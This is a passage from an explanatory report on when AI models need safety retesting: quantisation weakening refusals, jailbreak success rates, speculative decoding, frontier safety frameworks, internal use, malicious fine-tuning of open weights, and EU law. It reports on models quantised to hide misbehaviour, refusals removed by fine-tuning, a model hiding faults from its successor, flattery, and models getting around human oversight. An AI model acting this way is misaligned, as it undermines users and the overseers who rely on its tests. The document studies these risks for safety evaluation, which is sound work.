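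In ten versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by more than 10 percentage points while quality rose or fell by only about 2 points at most:

| Model and format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
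| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 2-bit GGUF | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The number of bits alone does not explain this, because the table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions but none of the 4-bit GGUF versions (Q4_K_M). An AI judge counted a change in refusals of less than 3 points for Q4_K_M in every model, but Kadadekar still rejected one of the six versions after the full set of safety checks.

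A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers, and all ten versions stayed in the same risk category. No human checked the labels, and the size of the losses depends on how refusals are counted. The largest change by the AI judge's count was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, and in one version that count differed from a keyword count by 65 points. The result is still good evidence that quality scores cannot replace safety tests, because a few clear counterexamples are enough. It does not show how often conversion weakens refusals in larger models.

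In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss in Llama 3 8B. On HarmBench, attacks on the model succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time at 16 bits and 21.0 per cent with 4-bit weights, while its general ability score fell only from 67.8 to 65.3 per cent. With 4-bit activations as well, the attack success rate reached 25.7 per cent, but the ability score fell to 56.0 per cent, so an ordinary quality check would have caught that version.

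Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B after quantising them to 8 and 4 bits with four methods. Three of the methods also fine-tuned the model, in this case on ten example conversations. Before quantisation, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests was 0.3 per cent for Llama and 9.2 per cent for Gemma. The table shows Llama's rates after quantisation.

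| Method | 8 bits, harmless examples | 4 bits, harmless examples | 4 bits, harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM: converts after training, then fine-tunes | 17.1% | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT: trains all weights with quantisation in view | 15.1% | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA: trains a small set of added weights | 41.7% | 42.3% | 85.3% |

Quality hardly changed. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 6.65 before quantisation and between 6.40 and 6.71 after 4-bit quantisation that used harmless examples. The LLM-QAT version scored higher than the original, even though it answered far more harmful requests.

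A 4-bit grid is about 16 times as coarse as an 8-bit one, yet the 4-bit and 8-bit results with harmless examples differ by less than 2 points. If rounding were the main cause, the gap should be much larger. Most of the damage therefore probably came from the fine-tuning, which also weakened refusals in the distillation experiments. Separating the two causes would have required fine-tuning a 16-bit model on the same examples.

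AWQ, the fourth method, involves no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested it under sampling settings that make refusals less reliable, and the highest attack success rate for 4-bit Llama was 42.4 per cent. The original model scored 25.1 per cent under the same settings, so that is the right baseline, not 0.3 per cent. Across six settings, the 4-bit version's rate was 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points higher than the original's for Llama and 5.7 to 7.5 points higher for Gemma. The 8-bit Llama's rate was also up to 15.9 points higher, although 8-bit conversion barely changed refusals in the other experiments described here, so something else in the set-up may have contributed.

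### Conversion methods designed to preserve safety

Standard conversion methods are designed to keep a model's outputs close to the original's, without giving extra importance to refusals. Chen and colleagues restored safety after quantisation by training the quantised model to prefer the original's answers to its own on the same prompts. The training changed only the weights that seemed most important for safety. It took 1.2 hours on one chip and reduced 4-bit Llama's attack success rate to 1.8 per cent.

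Wee and colleagues built safety into the conversion itself. Their method compares the quantised model with both the safety-trained model and the base model it came from, using the loss

*L* = KL(*p*<sub>safe</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>quantised</sub>) − *α* KL(*p*<sub>base</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>quantised</sub>).

KL measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, as it does in distillation. Lowering the first term keeps the quantised model close to the safety-trained one, and subtracting the second term pushes it away from the base model. The second term covers only the 500 tokens on which the base and safety-trained models differ most. Without this restriction, the method became unstable at high values of *α*.

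The researchers used 4 bits for both weights and activations. They measured safety with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test on which higher scores are better:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16 bits | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Safety-trained model, 16 bits | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| Best existing 4-bit method | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| New 4-bit method | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

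On Llama 3.1, the best existing method lost 5.1 of the 12.3 points that separated the safety-trained model from the base model. The new method recovered about half of that loss. On Qwen2, it improved the score by 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The gain for Llama 3.1 may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose *α* = 0.75 partly for its SafetyBench score. The other values they tried scored 58.1 to 59.0, still above 57.5, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. SafetyBench mainly tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour, and a model can recognise a dangerous request and still answer it.

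### Experiments that found little change

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) saw no comparable loss of safety. They gave 313 plain harmful requests to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The share of harmful answers changed by at most 3 percentage points, and at 4 bits it did not rise in any model. For Qwen3 8B it fell from 6.7 to 5.4 per cent, and for Gemma 2 9B it stayed at 2.2 per cent.

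A test of this size would easily have detected losses as large as the worst in Kadadekar's table, but it could miss a rise of two or three points. It also included no jailbreaks. The researchers also examined the models' internal activity before the first word of each answer. In three ordinary Qwen models, words linked to compliance became more prominent on dangerous prompts at 4 bits. That could be an early sign of weaker refusals, but polite refusals use some of the same words.

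Kaya's survey of earlier work also cites Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, for finding that 4-bit quantisation made little difference or, in some models, increased refusals.

Two researchers even got different results with the same model and method. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 22.7 points less often than the original, but Kaya found no significant change with AWQ. With GPTQ, Kadadekar's version refused harmful requests 20.9 points less often, while Kaya's complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. Both could be right, because they used different prompts and made the conversions separately, and AWQ and GPTQ can produce different weights depending on the software and sample text.

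### Comparing rounding errors with random errors

Kaya's main experiment, from November 2026, tested whether the audits disagree because they used different models. If so, any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding should push a given model in the same direction. The alternative is that the effect depends on the exact pattern of errors.

Kaya converted three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In the first test, the model received a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, which it had to continue. In the second, it received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole answer itself. The table shows how the share of compliant answers changed at 4 bits.

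| Model | Compliant answer already begun | Jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only Qwen2.5's rise and Llama's fall were statistically significant. Llama's compliance rate fell from 45.0 to 34.8 per cent. Its original and 4-bit versions differed on 67 jailbreak prompts. Only the original complied with 54 of these, and only the 4-bit version complied with the other 13. If conversion had no overall effect, the 67 should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

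But Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A developer that tested only harmful prompts would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

For comparison, 8-bit conversion changed the verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts in the first test without significantly changing the overall rate. Conversion can therefore change many individual verdicts without making a model safer or less safe overall.

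Kaya then used three kinds of control, which changed the original weights by the same amount as 4-bit rounding does but in other patterns. In the example at the start of this section, the rounding errors are 0, +0.02, −0.04 and +0.03. Reversing their signs gives weights of 0.70, −0.24, 0.08 and −0.36. Shuffling them among the weights might give 0.73, −0.22, 0.06 and −0.37. The third kind of control used random noise of the same size.

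| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, answer already begun | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit rounding | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Same errors with signs reversed | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Average of six shuffled or random versions | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |

The direction of the shift depended on the particular rounding errors, not just their size. Shuffled and random errors of the same size hardly moved each model on average, and reversing the actual errors seemed to reverse the effect, although neither reversed result was statistically significant by itself. Single random versions still shifted Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so a disturbance of this size can matter even when quantisation didn't cause it.

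Liu and colleagues had found that random noise raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B from 10.7 per cent to between 14.7 and 16.7 per cent. This does not contradict Kaya's result, because Liu and colleagues did not match the noise to the size of the rounding error, and the noise damaged the model's ability to predict text more than 4-bit weights did.

When Kaya applied only half the actual rounding error to Llama, compliance with jailbreaks still fell by 5.8 points. The model's predictions of ordinary text had barely changed, so a standard quality check would probably have missed the drop in compliance.

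The experiment is strong evidence about the cause of the two shifts but weaker evidence about their size. Kaya was the only human annotator, and the AI judge missed many harmful answers that Kaya identified. Qwen2.5's rise was 19.4 points based on Kaya's labels, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

All this safety evidence comes from models with at most 13 billion weights. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, which draws on more than 1,500 quantised checkpoints, reports that larger models lose less quality from quantisation, while models trained on more text lose more. Today's largest models are also trained on a lot of text, so it is hard to predict how 4-bit conversion would affect their refusals.

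### Testing a compressed version

Neither the number of bits nor a quality score reliably predicts how compression affects refusals, so the developer has to test the exact file it plans to release. It should give the original and compressed versions the same prompts, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look dangerous. The test needs enough prompts to rule out a meaningful worsening, as with a near-final checkpoint. Testing an 8-bit version as well shows how many answers change without any overall effect.

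Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit version significantly changed the rate of harmful answers. At 4 bits, Q4_K_M did well in both Kaya's and Kadadekar's experiments, though only on small models.

A quick first check could show which versions to test first. Kadadekar measured how much the wording and length of a model's refusals changed after compression. A score based on these changes flagged all ten dangerous versions and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. But Kadadekar set the score using the same 45 versions, so it may work less well on others, and a low score doesn't prove that a version is safe.

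Someone can also deliberately prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once quantised.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also makes a large model faster, but it doesn't change the model's weights or, in principle, its answers. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This pass takes little longer than producing a single token because much of the time is spent loading the weights from memory.

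Suppose the large model gives token *x* a probability of *p*(*x*) and the draft model gives it *q*(*x*). The system accepts a proposed token with probability

min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)).

It therefore always accepts a token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model does, and sometimes rejects it otherwise. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)), which is positive only for tokens that the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model does.

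Suppose Larch would begin an answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90 per cent of the time and "Sure" 10 per cent, while a draft model without safety training would use "Sorry" 40 per cent of the time and "Sure" 60 per cent.

| Draft proposes | How often | Accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 40% | Always | "Sorry" in 40% of cases |
| "Sure" | 60% | One time in six (0.1/0.6) | "Sure" in 10% of cases; rejected and replaced by "Sorry" in 50% |

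The final answer begins with "Sorry" 90 per cent of the time and "Sure" 10 per cent, exactly as Larch's would.

This works for any two models. The chance that the draft proposes *x* and the system accepts it is *q*(*x*) · min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), which equals min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)). The total chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(*p*, *q*), and this equals Σ max(0, *p* − *q*), the number that turns the replacement weights into probabilities. The two cancel, so a rejection followed by *x* has probability max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)). Adding the two routes gives

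min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) + max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*).

Each token therefore has the same probability as if the large model had written it alone, and so does the whole answer.

A poor draft model only makes the system slower. If the system accepts each token with an independent probability *a* and the draft proposes *k* tokens at a time, each pass of the large model produces on average

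(1 − *a*<sup>*k*+1</sup>)/(1 − *a*)

tokens, including the one the large model adds at the end. With four proposed tokens, that is 3.4 per pass at an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, but only 1.9 at 50 per cent.

The chance of a rejection, Σ max(0, *p* − *q*), is the total variation between the two models' probabilities. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a study of 19 language models in which the average total variation between an original and its compressed version was close to the share of answers that flipped. A difference that changes answers when one model replaces the other therefore only slows generation when one drafts for the other.

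If the software applies the rule exactly, the developer doesn't need to repeat tests of knowledge, refusals, jailbreak resistance or harmful tendencies for each new draft model. The draft model itself needs safety tests only if users can reach it directly. Test results for the large model carry over, but only from the version in use. If that is a 4-bit version, the output will match it, including any loss of refusals.

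The developer still has to test the software, since a mistake in the acceptance rule could cause it to accept too many draft tokens. At temperature 0, when the model always picks the most likely token, answers should be nearly identical with and without speculative decoding. At higher temperatures, the developer has to compare many answers statistically, because two correct runs can differ by chance.

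Chips also round their calculations, so checking five tokens together can give slightly different probabilities from calculating them one at a time. This may reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. Such differences are usually small, but the proof does not cover them because it assumes exact arithmetic.

Some systems gain speed by accepting any draft token to which the large model gives a high enough probability. If Larch accepted every token to which it gave a probability of at least 5 per cent, it would accept "Sure" every time the draft model proposed it, and the share of answers beginning with "Sure" would rise from 10 to 60 per cent. Because the draft model influences the answers under a relaxed rule like this, the developer has to test the two models together as a new configuration.

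Safeguards that monitor output as it is generated need a separate check. A classifier should score the accepted tokens, not the discarded drafts, and a probe must match the large model's internal activity to the right tokens. Tests of the large model alone would not reveal a mistake in either.

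## When developers repeat their tests

After compressing Larch or training it for another week, its developer has to decide whether to repeat all, some or none of the earlier tests. The largest AI companies address this in safety frameworks, published policies on which dangerous abilities they look for and what they do if they find one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks and lists the timing and frequency of tests as a common element. The first frameworks used numerical triggers for retesting. The newer ones mostly rely on the company's own judgement of whether a model is more capable than those it has already assessed.

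### Triggers based on training compute

The early triggers used effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If Larch 2 is trained with three times as much computation as Larch 1, and its algorithms are three times as efficient, it has nine times the effective compute.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic set its threshold at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of progress in post-training, which can improve a model a lot with little extra computation. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would double every 3.8 months, quadruple every 7.6 and grow sixfold every 9.8. Anthropic and Google DeepMind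 would then usually reach the three-month limit before their compute thresholds.

Anthropic extended the interval between its tests from three months to six because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time for thorough tests and better methods. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that some of them lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or make several attempts.

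A compute trigger misses many of the changes that matter. Larch Mini needs far less training than Larch but may have much of its skill, and raising the effort setting or relaxing a classifier requires no training. But a numerical trigger is easy to check. Anthropic could tell that it was three days late because its policy said three months. A company that promises to retest "significantly more capable" models can argue about what counts as significant.

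Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, replacing the compute trigger with regular reports on all its models and extra analyses for unusually capable ones.

### What the three frameworks require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches High before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

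OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and to changes that make the earlier assessment out of date, such as publishing the weights or allowing fine-tuning. OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only by testing, so it runs automated tests first and investigates further if the scores reach a warning level.

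The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company regularly tests its most powerful models for signs that they are approaching these levels. If a model reaches one, the company reviews the case for its safety before releasing it. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company also conducts this review before its own staff use them on a large scale.

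Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the assessment of each new model from a regular review of all of them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new frontier model, or a change that could reach a level its safeguards don't cover | Every release; all models every three to six months; extra analysis of a significantly more capable model | Regular tests of the most powerful models; a safety review once one reaches a critical level |
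| Version tested | The version planned for release, at its strongest settings and with almost no refusals | Several snapshots, then the release candidate | The model with added tools and software |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety and compliance councils |
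| What it publishes | System cards and addenda | System cards and redacted risk reports | Model cards and some separate safety reports |

At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model needs a full assessment work for the company that wants to release it. Outsiders can check that a system card exists, but they usually can't tell whether the company was right to leave out a test.

OpenAI's framework is due for replacement. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026, OpenAI called the original, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. But OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

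Astra's assessment also shows why repeating an old test may not be enough. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. For the safeguards, OpenAI repeated old tests to make sure that jailbreaks found in earlier rounds still failed. It also started a new round of red teaming.

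### Anthropic's system cards and risk reports

Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and explains in it whether the new model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report. A risk report covers every model the company has released, along with the company's security, its safeguards and the ways its models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also has to explain in the report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

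Under the policy, a risk report describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report, for example, covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The board and the trust need to approve it only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

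Anthropic may remove sensitive details from the public version of a report, but it must disclose each redaction and show the full text to at least 200 employees. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the redactions are too extensive for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. As of September, Anthropic did not think any of its released models had reached that level of capability.

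Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if, between reports, it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The rule for safeguards is looser. Anthropic must either keep to the practices it described or record the change, generally in the next report, and it should try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If it relaxed a classifier just after a report's coverage date, months could pass before the next report discussed the effect.

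The policy allows Anthropic to analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also says it may skip expensive studies for some models "which do not push the frontier", because such studies would probably not change the risk assessment. Its example is an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it.

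This is reasonable if the developer has good evidence that the new model is weaker. If Larch 1.1 scores below Larch 1 on every automated biology test and has the same safeguards, a trial with dozens of volunteers is unlikely to add much. But the developer needs the automated tests to know that the model is weaker. For example, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, for chemical and biological weapons, AI research and misalignment before concluding that it did not advance the frontier.

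### Comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. It tested the new model in every major risk area, but based several of its conclusions on comparisons with models it had already assessed. The table summarises what Anthropic reported.

| Risk area | Comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 | Below the threshold for novel weapons; same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1 |
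| AI research | Equal to Mythos 5.1 or slightly better | Far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers |
| Cyberattacks | Equal to or better than Mythos 5.1 on every reported test | No sign of novel offensive abilities; a temporarily wider safety margin |
| Misalignment | Assessment in the August risk report | Risk of catastrophe still low |

Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 in two of these areas, so Anthropic could not simply treat it as a weaker model covered by Mythos 5.1's results. For biology, Anthropic argued that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. But the red teamers used a helpful-only stand-in, which may have made those weaknesses look worse than they were in the released Mythos 5.1. Any such error could also affect the conclusion about Opus 5.5.

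Anthropic also had an outside group, METR (2026), test Opus 5.5 on AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It looked at whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Anthropic says the findings are consistent with its own. METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify compliance with any threshold or assess the model's alignment. Anthropic did not pay for the work but could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved.

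The cheaper tests showed changes that Anthropic would not have predicted from the comparison with Mythos 5.1. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled the topic of biological weapons better than Opus 5 but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. When Anthropic tested it as a coding and computer-use agent without the product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model it was compared with. So a model needs its own refusal tests even if its dangerous abilities are nearly the same as its predecessor's.

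### Use by the developer's own staff

Employees often use a model before the public does. They may give it access to the company's code, let it work for hours, and run it without the classifiers used in the public product. If Larch helps to train and test Larch 2, it could pass its own faults on to Larch 2 or hide them. Apollo Research's advice on the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 therefore covered internal use as well as public release.

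In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers misalignment less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company. The report also includes a section on the review that a model goes through before staff can use it. Under the company's policy, regular risk reports must cover some unreleased models, including any that do large-scale research entirely on their own. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may already be using the model during that time.

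OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in July 2026 in which the company gave some employees access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before internal use had not detected, and OpenAI suspended access. It used the failures to write new tests and improve the model's training. It also added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps, and gave employees more control over what the model was doing. Then it restored limited access.

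OpenAI argues that the case shows the value of releasing models gradually. A small group of employees did find the problem before millions of customers could. But those employees were also the first people exposed to the failures, so an internal trial needs its own safeguards and a way to stop the model quickly.

In November, OpenAI made internal use a separate stage between research and release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now has to pass one review before staff can use it outside research and another before public release. During research, the main protection is a sandbox. For internal use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely, and for public release it adds protection against misuse by customers. Release needs its own review because the public is much more likely than employees to attempt a jailbreak.

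This kind of review matters most for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates High for self-improvement. OpenAI's researchers could use such a model before its release to speed up their work, so a test on launch day would come too late to manage that risk.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers OpenAI's released models, but covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. It is therefore narrower in scope than the new reviews.

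OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes requiring safety documents for every frontier reinforcement learning run before training continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments that industries such as aviation use to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to make such arguments as rigorous for AI. If the rule takes effect, a developer will need to justify some checkpoints before training them further, even if nobody outside the research team will use them.

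### Testing what others could make from open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't review the versions that other people make from them, and it can't take the weights back. It has to estimate before release how dangerous those versions could become.

In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the method, which the researchers called malicious fine-tuning. They took the role of a skilled attacker with a large budget.

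First they trained the model to stop refusing, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text, and let it run code and use other tools.

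The researchers compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. They also compared it with open models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.

| Compared with | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Weaker in both biology and cybersecurity | Suggests that even a hostile version would stay below High |
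| Existing open models | Possibly slightly better in biology, but no large advance overall | Suggests that the release would give attackers little they did not already have |

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models. The method was much better than testing only the original weights, because an attacker can remove refusals by fine-tuning. It also justified using one assessment for both models, because if gpt-oss-120b stayed below High after this training, the smaller gpt-oss-20b probably would too.

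"Worst case" is still an overstatement. The researchers tried the best methods they had in 2025, but attackers can keep working on the same weights for years, with better training methods and tools. They could also combine gpt-oss with another model that is stronger at part of the task. The first comparison also depends on the quality of OpenAI's tests of o3. If those tests had missed some of o3's abilities, a model could have scored below o3 and still been above the High level.

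The comparison with other open models can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best one already available, each release looks harmless, but after ten releases the chance has risen by ten points. The comparison with o3 helps reveal this because it measures the model against a fixed level of danger.

### The dispute over inherited assessments

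Critics complain that companies can avoid a full assessment by deciding that a model is not important enough to need one. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no system card because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental version in March 2025, but published a model card only some weeks later.

The complaint became stronger when Anthropic rewrote its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises people had relied on, and that its basic principle is flexibility. This criticism applies to inherited assessments, though it is not specifically about them, because a flexible rule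 gives the company more room to decide that an old result is good enough.

Developers argue that repeating every test wastes time that their best testers could spend on stronger models. A strict timetable led to rushed tests at Anthropic in 2024, which supports their argument. A company that had to run an uplift trial for every small update might also run worse trials, or delay updates that make a model safer.

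The record suggests that developers are mostly right that expensive studies of dangerous abilities need not be repeated for every update, and that critics are mostly right that behaviour should be retested. GPT-4o's flattery and the weaker self-harm results of GPT-5.6 Sol appeared in updates that did not greatly change what the models could do. An uplift trial for biological weapons would have found neither problem, but cheap automated tests could detect both. Soon after GPT-4.1's release, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that fine-tuning it on insecure code produced misaligned answers much more often than the same training did in GPT-4o. Results for GPT-4o were therefore a poor guide to the newer model, though this does not show that ordinary users were in danger.

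Anthropic's smaller models show that the choice of comparison matters. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's frontier and posed very low alignment risk, though more than earlier Sonnet models. The next model changed more than Sonnet 5 had. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that it scored 70.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, up from 10.3 for Sonnet 5. Its cyber abilities were comparable to those of Opus 5, so it became the first Sonnet model to get cyber safeguards and fallback like those of Anthropic's strongest models. If Anthropic had carried over its assessment of Sonnet 5, it could have released the new model with too little protection. Comparing the model with Opus 5 led to the right safeguards, but Anthropic had to test Sonnet 5.5 to make that comparison.

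An inherited assessment can also become outdated when the new model has not changed. In July 2026, Anthropic judged the alignment risk of Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, whose risk it had rated very low. In August, it raised its general estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about its models' behaviour. The comparison may have been correct, but the rating it relied on had lasted only a few weeks. A developer therefore needs a record of which assessments depend on which earlier ones, so that when one proves too optimistic, it can also revise those that depend on it.

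Small differences can also add up over a series of releases. Suppose Larch's developer accepts any new version that scores no more than 3 points above the previous one on a test of dangerous biology. After five updates, the latest Larch could be 15 points above the last version that experts studied in person, even though each update was within the limit. The developer can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, and repeating the expensive studies once the total difference is large enough to matter. Anthropic could do this every three to six months as part of its regular risk reports, but its policy does not require a new uplift trial or new expert red teaming for each report.

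## What the law says about new and modified versions

A company can change its own testing policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it must still follow the law. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to changed versions of the largest models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. These laws rely on measures of computing power and on words such as "significant" and "substantially" rather than listing separate tests for each form of a model, so a developer still has to decide whether a particular change matters.

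### When a model's life begins in the EU

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

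For many language models, a developer can estimate the training compute *C* from the number of weights *P* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*C* ≈ 6 · *P* · *D*.

If Larch's developer trained its 70 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens, the total is about 1.26 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the stricter rules apply.

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run. Whatever the same provider later develops from that run "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

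Larch's checkpoints, helpful-only version, release and updates are therefore all one model under EU law. A product called Larch 2 would be a new model if the developer pretrained it from scratch, but it would be the same model if the developer kept training Larch 1, however long the extra training took.

A version that counts as the same model still needs testing, because the provider has to assess systemic risk throughout the model's life. Under the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company runs quick tests, such as automated ones, at points it sets in advance, and does a full risk assessment before release.

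A company must repeat the full assessment if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more computation during use. If the company makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. It can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate.

The company must also send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools or computing power have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

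The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

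### The one-third test for other companies

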